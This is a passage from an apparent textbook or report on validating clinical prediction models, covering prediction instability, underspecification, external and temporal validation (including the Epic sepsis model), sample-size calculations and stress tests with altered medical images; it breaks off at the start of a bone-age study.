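Riley and Collins tried the bootstrap on GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. Riley and Collins predicted these deaths from seven inputs, including age, sex and low blood pressure, and varied the method and the number of patients. The table shows the MAPE averaged over all patients. LASSO is a form of regression that shrinks the inputs' weights and drops some inputs entirely.

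| Patients | Method | Average MAPE, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | Logistic regression | 0.27 |
| 300 | Logistic regression | 3.0 |
| 752 | LASSO | 1.9 |
| 752 | Random forest, default settings | 4.7 |
| 752 | Random forest, trees limited to three levels | 1.9 |
| 752 | The same limited forest, with 300 of the patients set aside for recalibration | 4.5 |

Sample size had a large effect, but so did choices that a published article might mention only briefly. Limiting the depth of the trees cut the average MAPE by more than half. Setting patients aside to improve calibration more than doubled the average MAPE, mainly because it left fewer patients for building the forest.

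The researchers' own sample-size formula recommends at least 752 patients for this task. Even with that many, a patient with an original risk of 40% had a stability interval of about 20% to 60% with LASSO. The formula is designed to give an accurate average risk and limit overfitting, but stable predictions for individuals can require far more data.

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, calculated the classification instability index on the same data, using LASSO with eight inputs and a threshold of 10%. With all 40,830 patients, the index was small except very close to the threshold. They also developed the model from only 500 patients, of whom 35 had died. Some patients with an original predicted risk of 20%, twice the threshold, had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model. For a patient at that risk,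 the rebuilt models' predictions ranged from about 0% to 80%.

The AUC didn't show any of this. The model built from 500 patients had an AUC of 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 for the full dataset, and 95% of its rebuilt versions had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.82. Published "stability analyses" sometimes report only such averages. *Ensemble machine learning for predicting renal function decline in chronic kidney disease* gives an AUC of 0.87 ± 0.02, with similarly narrow ranges for sensitivity, specificity and calibration, as evidence of consistent performance. These figures are evidence about average performance, but they don't show whether the same patients were flagged each time.

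### Variation from random starts

Two training runs on identical data can also produce different models, because neural network training starts from random weights and processes the patients in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this effect separately from that of resampling. They trained each type of model 100 times on different samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with only the random seed changing, and made predictions for 10,000 other patients. They repeated the experiment with training samples of 500 and 5,000.

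Their measure of changed decisions is the decision flip rate, the proportion of model pairs that classify a patient differently. It differs from the classification instability index. When 70 of 200 models flag a patient, 70 × 130 of the 19,900 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 46%, even though 35% of the models flag the patient. The flip rate peaks at about 50%, when half of the models flag the patient. Readers who compare two studies should check which measure each one uses.

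On GUSTO-I, Miller and Blume compared a nine-parameter logistic regression with a 34,381-parameter neural network. The two performed about equally well on average, but the network's predictions for individual patients varied more in every condition. They varied most for high-risk patients, whose risk was far above the threshold of about 7%, so much of this variation changed no decisions. Decisions changed mostly for patients near the threshold, and they changed less often with more training data.

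Miller and Blume present the GUSTO-I results as curves and give exact figures for a simulation in which they knew every patient's true risk. The table shows the width of the middle 95% of predictions, in percentage points, for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%. "Random fitting" means the software adjusted the weights using small random batches of patients.

| Model | New samples of 500 | New seeds only, 500 | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds only, 5,000 |
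|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random fitting | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume conclude that random seeds alone can cause about as much variation as new data. The simulation only partly supports this. For the neural network, seeds caused 28% as much variation as new samples of 500 patients and 60% as much as new samples of 5,000. At 5,000 patients, the logistic regression with random fitting varied more between seeds than the network did. Some of the instability therefore comes from the fitting procedure rather than the size of the model, and developers may be able to remove it by using an exact method or training for longer.

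The clinical evidence covers one dataset and one outcome, with a few inputs that suit logistic regression well. It doesn't show that neural networks are less stable on X-rays, where logistic regression on raw pixels would be of little use.

### Underspecification

Random seeds matter because the development data often don't contain enough information to single out one model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. The problem resembles a system with more unknowns than equations.

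Suppose two blood markers, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the development data. Scores based on x₁ alone, x₂ alone or their average will give identical predictions for every patient, including those in the test set. At another hospital, many patients take a drug that raises x₂ without affecting the disease. The score based on x₁ alone stays correct there, while the other two rise. The random seed may have determined which of the three scores the developers got.

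Underspecification differs from an ordinary shortcut, which helps a model on the development data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carries information about the surgeon's judgement, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. Retraining with another seed would probably lead to the same fault. In an underspecified procedure, a model without the fault may exist and have equally good test results, but nothing in the procedure makes that model more likely to be selected.

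D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only details such as the random seed, and confirmed that all versions did equally well on ordinary test data. They then stress-tested the versions, for example on a particular subgroup of patients or on images from another device. If all versions get worse by the same amount, the likely cause is a mismatch between the development data and the new conditions. If some versions do well and others badly, the training procedure is underspecified. The team found differences between versions in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

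A good stress-test result for a clinical model applies only to the weights that were tested. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the result may no longer hold, even if the training data and AUC are the same.

### Predictive multiplicity in medical images

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured it by training 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds and X-rays. They trained 50 versions of each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. They did not use the bootstrap because they considered it largely infeasible for modern networks.

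In the main experiments, a statistical test could distinguish only two of the networks from the best version in their group. The networks with the best validation results often did worse than others on the test set, so picking the one with the highest validation score was little better than picking at random. The versions may still have differed in quality. The accuracy of one design on breast ultrasound varied by up to 16 percentage points, and there may have been too few test images to confirm a difference that large.

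The proportion of images that received conflicting classifications ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Lockfisch and colleagues count an image as unstable if even one of the 50 versions differs from the rest, so an unstable image may still have received the same classification from 49 of them. The rate at which two versions differ gives a better sense of scale. By a rule of thumb they cite, this rate roughly equals a single version's error rate in well-calibrated groups of networks, so at 91% accuracy two versions would differ on about 9% of images.

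In their tests, a larger network seems to make classifications more stable where it also reduces errors. Replacing a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the proportion of images that all versions classified the same way rose by about ten percentage points. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose by 4.4 points and the proportion of stable images by about 13. On the other three datasets, the larger network was hardly more accurate or more stable. These results seem to contradict those of Miller and Blume, but their larger model had no such advantage in accuracy on GUSTO-I, so its extra flexibility mostly added variation.

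Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several networks and sending a case to a doctor when too few of them agree. Averaging many models reduces instability, but Riley and colleagues warn that it doesn't eliminate it. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes building the bootstrap into the training of a single model, which is easier to interpret than an average of hundreds. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) argues that reporting conflicts between models' predictions for individual people could help providers meet the Act's accuracy provisions.

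### Mapping the space between patients

Rebuilding a model shows how much its decision boundary moves, but developers may also want to know how a finished model divides up the space of possible images around those of its patients. Even thousands of X-rays leave gaps in this space, because it has one dimension for every pixel. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, filled some of the gaps with artificial images. They published the method in *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (*Journal of Medical Imaging*, 2024).

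The method starts with three X-rays, x₁, x₂ and x₃, from patients of the same sex, race, age group and COVID-19 status. Each virtual sample is a weighted average of them, pixel by pixel:

x = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃, with a + b + c = 1

All mixtures of three patients' samples lie on the plane through the three originals. The researchers spread mixtures evenly across the triangle between the originals, ran the model on each one and recorded the proportion in each class. If all three patients have COVID-19 and the model classifies 40 of 100 mixtures as negative, it assigns 40% of that triangle to the wrong class. The researchers repeated this for 50 triplets in each of 16 patient subgroups and averaged the results.

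The models classified sex, race, age group and COVID-19 status. Each was an average of 20 networks with different random starts, which made the regions more consistent. The development data included only Black and white patients in their 40s and 60s. The researchers set each threshold so that both kinds of error were about equally common, yet in all four tasks one class took up a disproportionate share of the space. They called it the preferred class and predicted that the models would choose it too often for patients from subgroups missing from the development data.

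The next table shows the percentage of patients the models classified correctly, first in subgroups present in the development data and then in new subgroups. In each pair, the preferred class comes first.

| Task | Preferred class and alternative | Known subgroups | New subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 status | Negative, positive | 64.1%, 63.8% | 75.7%, 57.2% |
| Sex | Female, male | 89.9%, 86.6% | 91.5%, 80.4% |
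| Age group | 60s, 40s | 79.9%, 73.6% | 78.6%, 75.6% |
| Race | White, Black | 79.2%, 80.0% | 76.8%, 78.6% |

The prediction held clearly for COVID-19 status and sex. For COVID-19, the gap grew from 0.3 to 18.5 points, although the AUC did not fall substantially. The models missed more infected patients and raised fewer false alarms, a change that matters to a hospital but would not have shown in the AUC. For age the gap shrank, and for race the preferred class did slightly worse than the other. Burgon and colleagues suggest that the models could handle patients who differed from the development data in only one attribute, as in the age and race tasks, but not patients who could differ in two.

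They also tested patients of other races, for whom neither available answer was right. The models classified 71% of these patients as white, in line with the prediction.

The method shows which way a model may err, but not how far the model can be trusted on new patients. Burgon and colleagues say it can't rank two models by how well they generalise, and they don't know how large the test set must be or why a particular class is preferred. They tested only one network design, on one type of digital X-ray from one image archive. Mixing three chest X-rays also produces a blurred overlay that no scanner would produce, so part of the preference may be a reaction to the blur. The experiment didn't separate this from the effect of patient characteristics.

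### Does instability matter for borderline patients?

It is tempting to dismiss flips near the threshold, since those patients are borderline anyway. The cost formula behind the threshold supports this up to a point. Let H be the harm of an unnecessary intervention, C_FP − C_TN, and let S be the benefit of a necessary one, C_FN − C_TP. The expected loss from making the wrong decision for a patient with true risk p then works out as

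(H + S) · |p − t|

The loss is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance from it. In the ovarian tumour example, H was 5, S was 80 and the threshold was about 6%. Failing to operate on a woman with a true risk of 7% adds about one percentage point to her chance of death or severe harm. With a true risk of 20%, it adds 12 points.

But p in this formula is the true risk, and a clinician sees only the model's score. If a model is unstable, a score close to the threshold is weak evidence that the true risk is close to it. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, one person had a true risk of about 50%, but models developed from 100 patients gave that person scores from 14% to 85%. With a threshold of 15%, the person would have looked like a borderline case under the model that gave 14%. The objection therefore works best for models that are already stable and well calibrated.

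Decisions can also be unstable for patients who don't look borderline, such as the heart-attack patients at twice the threshold. An expected loss of zero is also only an average over many patients. If the random seed determined whether a particular woman had an operation, her doctor can't give her a medical reason for the decision.

How much this instability matters depends on what the model is used for. Riley and colleagues point out that prescribing statins to everyone with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10% may still prevent disease in the population, even if another model would have selected somewhat different people. A health service could accept that difference for a cheap, low-risk drug. For surgery, it would be reasonable to report the stability interval next to the score, and to repeat measurements or ask for a second opinion when the interval includes the threshold.

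### Stable but wrong

A rule that gives every patient a risk of 7% is stable but useless. Miller and Blume note that simple models such as logistic regression also vary little, but may be systematically wrong when the real relation between inputs and risk is more complicated than the model assumes. Choosing the most stable model without checking its accuracy would favour models with such errors.

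Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 versions misclassified in the same way. Measures of instability show no instability for these patients, so a rule that refers cases to a doctor only when the versions differ would miss these errors. With a larger network, the versions disagreed on some of these images, which at least made those errors detectable.

Shortcuts produce consistent errors as well. In the earlier X-ray marker example, almost every model rebuilt from a large sample of the first hospital's patients would flag exactly the patients with the marker. The classification instability index would be close to zero, even though the model fails at the second hospital. Bootstrap samples contain only patients from the development dataset, so testers need patients from somewhere else to see what happens when the link between marker and disease disappears.

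## Validating the model on other hospitals and later years

External validation tests a finished model on patients from hospitals or periods that played no part in its development. The model usually does worse than it did in the developer's own tests. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that externally validated 86 image-reading algorithms. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data, whereas about half would have if the differences were due only to chance. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

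None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined explained the size of the loss, so it is hard to tell from a published description which algorithm will fail elsewhere. The external datasets were typically smaller, which makes each loss uncertain, and researchers with very poor external results may not have published them. Most developers don't test on external data at all. Gao notes in *Exploring Model Generalizability* that only 83 of the 6,018 papers the review went through had done so.

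### The procedure

1. Freeze the model. Record the software version, the weights, the steps that prepare the inputs, the rule for missing values and the operating threshold. Nobody changes any of these until the results are in.
2. Choose hospitals and periods that differ from the development data in ways that matter for the intended use, such as the scanner, the referral route or the definition of the disease.
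3. Write down the success criteria before anyone sees a result. For example, the model must detect at least 75% of cases at its threshold and raise no more than six alerts for each true case, and the number of events must be within 20% of the number it predicts.
4. Calculate how many patients with the disease the study needs in order to judge those criteria.
5. Run the model on all eligible patients in the chosen period. Report the results with confidence intervals for each site and each important subgroup, and count the patients for whom the model gave no score.
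6. Decide whether to use the model, restrict it to the settings where it passed, or reject it. If developers recalibrate it or move its threshold, the result is a new version, which needs testing on patients who played no part in the adjustment.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence, from building a high-quality dataset to judging clinical usefulness.

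### Other places or later years

Many developers split one dataset at random and test on the part they held back, so both parts contain the same scanners, habits and shortcuts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on randomly held-back images. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and on details such as how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance.

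A temporal split tests the model on later patients from the same hospital. It can reveal drift, and it suits a hospital that wants to know whether a model trained on its own records still works. Because the site stays the same, a shortcut such as a ward's X-ray marker may still work on the later data and go unnoticed. Staff should also keep all of a patient's records in one set, since someone admitted both before and after the cut-off date would otherwise appear in both.

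With a geographic split, the test patients come from other hospitals. A hospital considering buying a model needs this evidence, preferably from hospitals like itself. In a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres, which Van Calster and colleagues summarise, 26% of patients at oncology centres had cancer, against 10% elsewhere. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. Validating only at oncology centres would have overstated the models' performance at a general hospital. Testing on recent patients at new hospitals is the most demanding option, but a failure there doesn't show whether time or place caused it.

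Developers with data from, say, six hospitals can build the model on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site once. This "internal-external" cross-validation shows how much performance varies between hospitals. However, it tests six slightly different models, so the final model still needs a separate test.

### Why the AUC is not enough

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in healthy patients and 2 in patients with the disease. The operating threshold is 1. Sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The difference between a random sick patient's score and a random healthy patient's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

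A new scanner adds 0.5 to every score. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUC, but many healthy patients now score above 1. The table also shows a scanner that subtracts 0.5.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 37% |
| New scanner, scores 0.5 higher | 0.92 | 93% | 69% | 25% |
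| New scanner, scores 0.5 lower | 0.92 | 69% | 93% | 53% |

With the higher scores, false alarms rise from 143 to 278 per 1,000 patients. With the lower scores, the model misses 31% of sick patients instead of 16%. The AUC is the same in all three situations, so a validation report must also include calibration and the sensitivity, specificity and predictive value at the frozen threshold.

The AUC can also fall when the model is no worse. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank, so a more uniform group gives a lower AUC. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the more uniform patients. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend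 to enrol similar patients.

### How many patients

For sensitivity, only patients with the disease count. If a study includes n of them and the sensitivity is s, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/n)

The next table applies this to a sensitivity of 80%. Its last column shows how many patients the study must include in total if 5% have the disease.

| Patients with the disease | Margin, percentage points | Range around 80% | Total patients |
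|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 69% to 91% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 8 | 72% to 88% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 6 | 74% to 86% | 4,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 76% to 84% | 8,000 |

If a model detects 80% of cases in a test with 50 sick patients, its true miss rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth to almost a third. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many patients.

The margin also affects whether a hospital accepts the model. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the range to be at least 75%. If the study finds a sensitivity of 80%, the model will be rejected if the study included 50 sick patients but accepted if it included 400. Even with 400, a model whose true sensitivity is 80% has to score at least 79% in the study, and it will fall short by chance about three times in ten. Subgroups need their own calculation. If 40 of the 400 belong to a particular ethnic group, the margin for that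 group is about 12 points.

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. It recommends validation samples with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Researchers now prefer to calculate the sample size for the specific model and measure of interest. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found sample sizes based on simulation more reliable than such rules of thumb.

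### How a validation goes wrong

Leakage occurs when information from the test patients reaches the model during development. The same patient's scans may be in both the training and test sets, or developers may copy rare cases to balance the data before they split it, so that copies end up in both. Gao recommends splitting first and keeping all of a patient's data in the same set. A public database also can't serve as new data if the developer has already used it to choose between designs. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies it covered had external validation, mostly on public databases.

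A test set can also be too easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions a public collection of breast ultrasounds that contained very straightforward examples. Clinicians also see blurred images, unusual anatomy and borderline lesions. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better on external data than on internal data, because leakage or an unrepresentative dataset may explain the result.

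Retuning the threshold on the test data hides the kind of failure in the scanner example. A researcher who noticed the higher scores could move the threshold to 1.5 and report a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. But the hospital would still be running the model with a threshold of 1, where its specificity is 69%. With few patients, retuning also fits the threshold to chance variation in the test data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

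### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital records software, released a logistic regression in 2018 that recalculates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

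The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the Michigan team found that the model raised alerts in 18% of stays (6,971) but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709). It detected the other 843, so about 12% of the alerts were correct. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have made the most difference for them.

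Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The dispute was partly about definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and discarded scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but rested on a definition with little clinical meaning. The fall in AUC therefore reflects both a new hospital and a stricter test. Elsewhere, AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

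In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it prospectively on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

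| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. A higher AUC did not guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

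The researchers set the thresholds on the same data they used for testing. This makes the sites easy to compare, but a hospital that adopts another hospital's threshold can't expect the same results. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have detected fewer than 60% of cases. The last column also matters because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises against using scores from that hour if the count is missing. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

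All four systems had retrained the model on their own earlier patients. The study is therefore closer to temporal validations of four related models than to a geographic validation of one model, and it can't show how the model would perform without local retraining. The model was also in clinical use, so its alerts may have prompted clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the sepsis definition. That would make the alerts look more accurate, but the effect was probably small because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

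In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided that problem with a silent test, in which the software stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians. They ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

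The choice of patients mattered as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition that gave an overall AUC of 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the overall AUC therefore came from distinguishing patients who were well enough to go home from those who were not.

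Researchers must also decide whether to judge the model once per patient or at every score. Judged per patient, an alert counts as correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay, but a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether sepsis is likely in the next few hours. In the study of four health systems, only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

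### Performance over the years

Testing a model on old records from other hospitals does not show how well it will perform next year. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, examined performance in later periods using six sources of American data, including cancer registries, COVID-19 records, intensive care stays and chest X-rays. For each year or month, they trained a model only on data available by then and tested it on every later period. They compared the results with those from a standard random split across all years.

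Models tested with the random split mostly had higher AUCs than any model developers could have deployed at the time, because their training data included patients from later dates. Random splits were still the norm, and none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account.

The size of the decline varied greatly. Models that predicted five-year survival from lung cancer improved suddenly in 1988, when the registries introduced new fields for the extent of disease. Many got sharply worse around 2003, when the registries dropped those fields. Models trained on all past years were less affected than those trained on only the latest four years, probably because their training data also included patients without those fields. In the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data, the AUC was fairly stable over about a decade.

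That stability is only partly reassuring. Two of the three stable sources give each patient's date only to within three years, which may smooth out sudden changes. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the models ranked patients but not the accuracy of the predicted risks, which is what deteriorated in the kidney injury and heart surgery studies.

Testing on patients from later years also changed which model looked best. With a random split, a neural network matched or beat logistic regression on all three cancers. On later patients, logistic regression overtook it after about four years for lung cancer, five for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer. For lung cancer, a hospital that expects to retrain every year could reasonably choose the network, while one that expects to use the same model for a decade without retraining has reason to prefer logistic regression.

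### Can a model ever be validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because performance depends on the patients, the period, and how staff measure and record data, all of which vary. A study samples a few combinations of these and can't establish how the model will perform under another. They also reject common pass marks, such as an AUC above 0.7 or 0.8, as having no scientific basis. They add that if journals insist on one external validation per paper, developers may report only the hospital where the model did well.

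Their strongest evidence comes from a model that predicted death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. They used the variation between groups to calculate a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group should lie. The interval for the AUC was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but its interval was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

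Regulators and hospitals still have to decide whether to approve or use a model. If they waited for proof that it works everywhere, they would never use one, and patients would miss the benefits of good models. Van Calster and colleagues partly accept this argument. They consider good, consistent results across tens of varied, recent settings important and reassuring, though not a guarantee. In practice, the disagreement is mostly about what an approval should claim. "Validated" is too broad, but a study can show that a given version, at a given threshold, met stated criteria in certain kinds of hospital in certain years. The FDA's expectation of data from several sites fits this view.

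Each hospital still has work to do after a model is approved on these terms. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes an FDA-cleared program for spotting broken neck bones on scans. Its sensitivity was about 90% in one large study but about 55% in a later evaluation in routine use. The fractures may have been more visible in some patients than in others, but a hospital that relied on the first figure could have been badly misled.

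### What local validation costs

Most of the cost of validation is staff time. For their silent test, Dutta and colleagues had to match the model's inputs to local records, train the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters, write database queries for three definitions of sepsis and check a random sample of 35 patient records by hand. They then collected the model's scores for five and a half months. For an imaging model, the main expense is likely to be establishing the correct diagnoses. If 5% of patients have the disease, a study with 100 sick patients needs 2,000 scans. Two radiologists who each spend five minutes on every scan would need about 330 hours in total.

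Small hospitals need a long time to collect enough cases to validate a model, and more funding doesn't shorten it. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them. If each had half, one hospital would need about 11 months to reach 100 cases and almost two years to reach 200. By then, its patients or equipment might have changed.

Hospitals can share some of the validation work. In the study of four health systems, each ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results, so no patient data left the site. Small hospitals with the same equipment and similar patients could combine their results in this way, although the combined figure might hide the model's failure at one hospital.

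Even 50 cases are enough for a rough check of calibration. The margin of error on the ratio of observed to predicted cases is then a little under 30%, which is too wide to confirm that the model is well calibrated but narrow enough to detect a model that predicts twice as many cases as the hospital sees.

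## Stress tests with altered images and measurements

A hospital can't validate a model on images from a scanner it hasn't installed yet, and a small hospital may wait years for enough cases. In either situation, a tester can alter images or records with known diagnoses to imitate the expected change, then run the model again. This stress test needs no new patients, but its reliability depends on how closely the alterations resemble the real change.

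### Designing the test

1. Choose alterations from the list of expected changes. If the new scanner produces darker images, darken the images. If the new hospital measures lactate less often, delete lactate values.
2. Measure how much real images or readings vary, and set the range of each alteration accordingly.
3. Confirm that the correct diagnosis stays the same. A radiologist can read a sample of altered images without seeing the originals. Blur may erase a small nodule, and a model that then finds nothing has made no mistake.
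4. Write down the pass criteria before running the model. For example, within the real range, sensitivity may fall by at most three percentage points and at most 5% of decisions may change.
5. Increase each alteration in steps, from none to somewhat beyond the real range, and keep the operating threshold fixed.
6. At each step, report sensitivity, specificity and the number of decisions that change in each direction.

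Suppose the test includes 200 patients with the disease. The model flags 170 of them before the alteration. Afterwards, it no longer flags 30 of those 170, but it flags 10 others that it had missed.

| | Flagged after | Not flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Not flagged before | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%, a net loss of 20 detected patients, but 40 patients get a different decision. The model misses 30 patients it had detected before and detects 10 it had missed. If it had lost 20 and gained 20, sensitivity would have stayed at 85% with just as many changed decisions. The 10 new detections are not a real improvement, because the decision for those patients depends on something like the brightness of the image.

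With b losses and c gains among n patients, the 95% margin of error on the change in sensitivity is about

1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin of error here is six percentage points, so the true loss could be from 4 to 16 points. The tester needs a second table for healthy patients, where a newly flagged patient is a false alarm.

The flip count also depends on how many alterations the tester tries. If each of ten alterations independently flips 2% of decisions, about 18% of patients will have at least one flip. Counts of "unstable" patients from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar sets of alterations.

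### How much real photographs vary

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles and confirmed that the networks performed about as well as dermatologists. The researchers then rotated and flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. These alterations led to wrong decisions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset.

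The median change in score was small, at 1.4 percentage points. Still, in a set of images from remote consultations, the scores for 16 of the 101 lesions crossed the operating threshold of 20.9% under at least one alteration. The networks had been trained on the same kinds of alteration, so such training doesn't guarantee stable decisions.

For some lesions, Young and colleagues also had several real photographs, taken from different angles and at different magnifications during one clinic visit. The model's decision changed between photographs for 24 of 79 such lesions (30%). That is nearly twice the share that changed under the artificial alterations, which suggests that the alterations were too mild. The comparison is rough because, with only 79 lesions, the 30% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

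Repeat photographs are an easy way to set the range for a stress test. Counting how often the model's classification changes between two photographs of the same lesion doesn't require a diagnosis, so a clinic can collect a few dozen pairs without waiting for biopsies.

### Increasing the severity in steps

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, altered the contrast, brightness, sharpness, mid-tones and blur of chest X-rays and skin photographs, each at six levels of severity. In most cases the AUC hardly changed, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold changed, as in the earlier scanner example.

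The effects grew steadily with severity, so Islam and colleagues reported just one level in each direction. A tester can't assume the same pattern in a new model without trying several levels, because performance may change little at low severity and then drop sharply.

Vision transformers, a newer network design, were more stable than older convolutional networks. Much of that advantage disappeared without initial training on everyday photographs, so the design alone doesn't explain it. Predictions were also more sensitive for some diagnoses and patient groups than for others, which is a reason to count flips separately for each.

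### The bone-age study

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and compare it with the child's actual age to detect abnormal growth. In 2017 a network from the company 16Bit won a competition to estimate bone age. Researchers at the University of Maryland later tested it on 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from another collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. It did about equally well on unaltered images from both sets, so it passed external validation.

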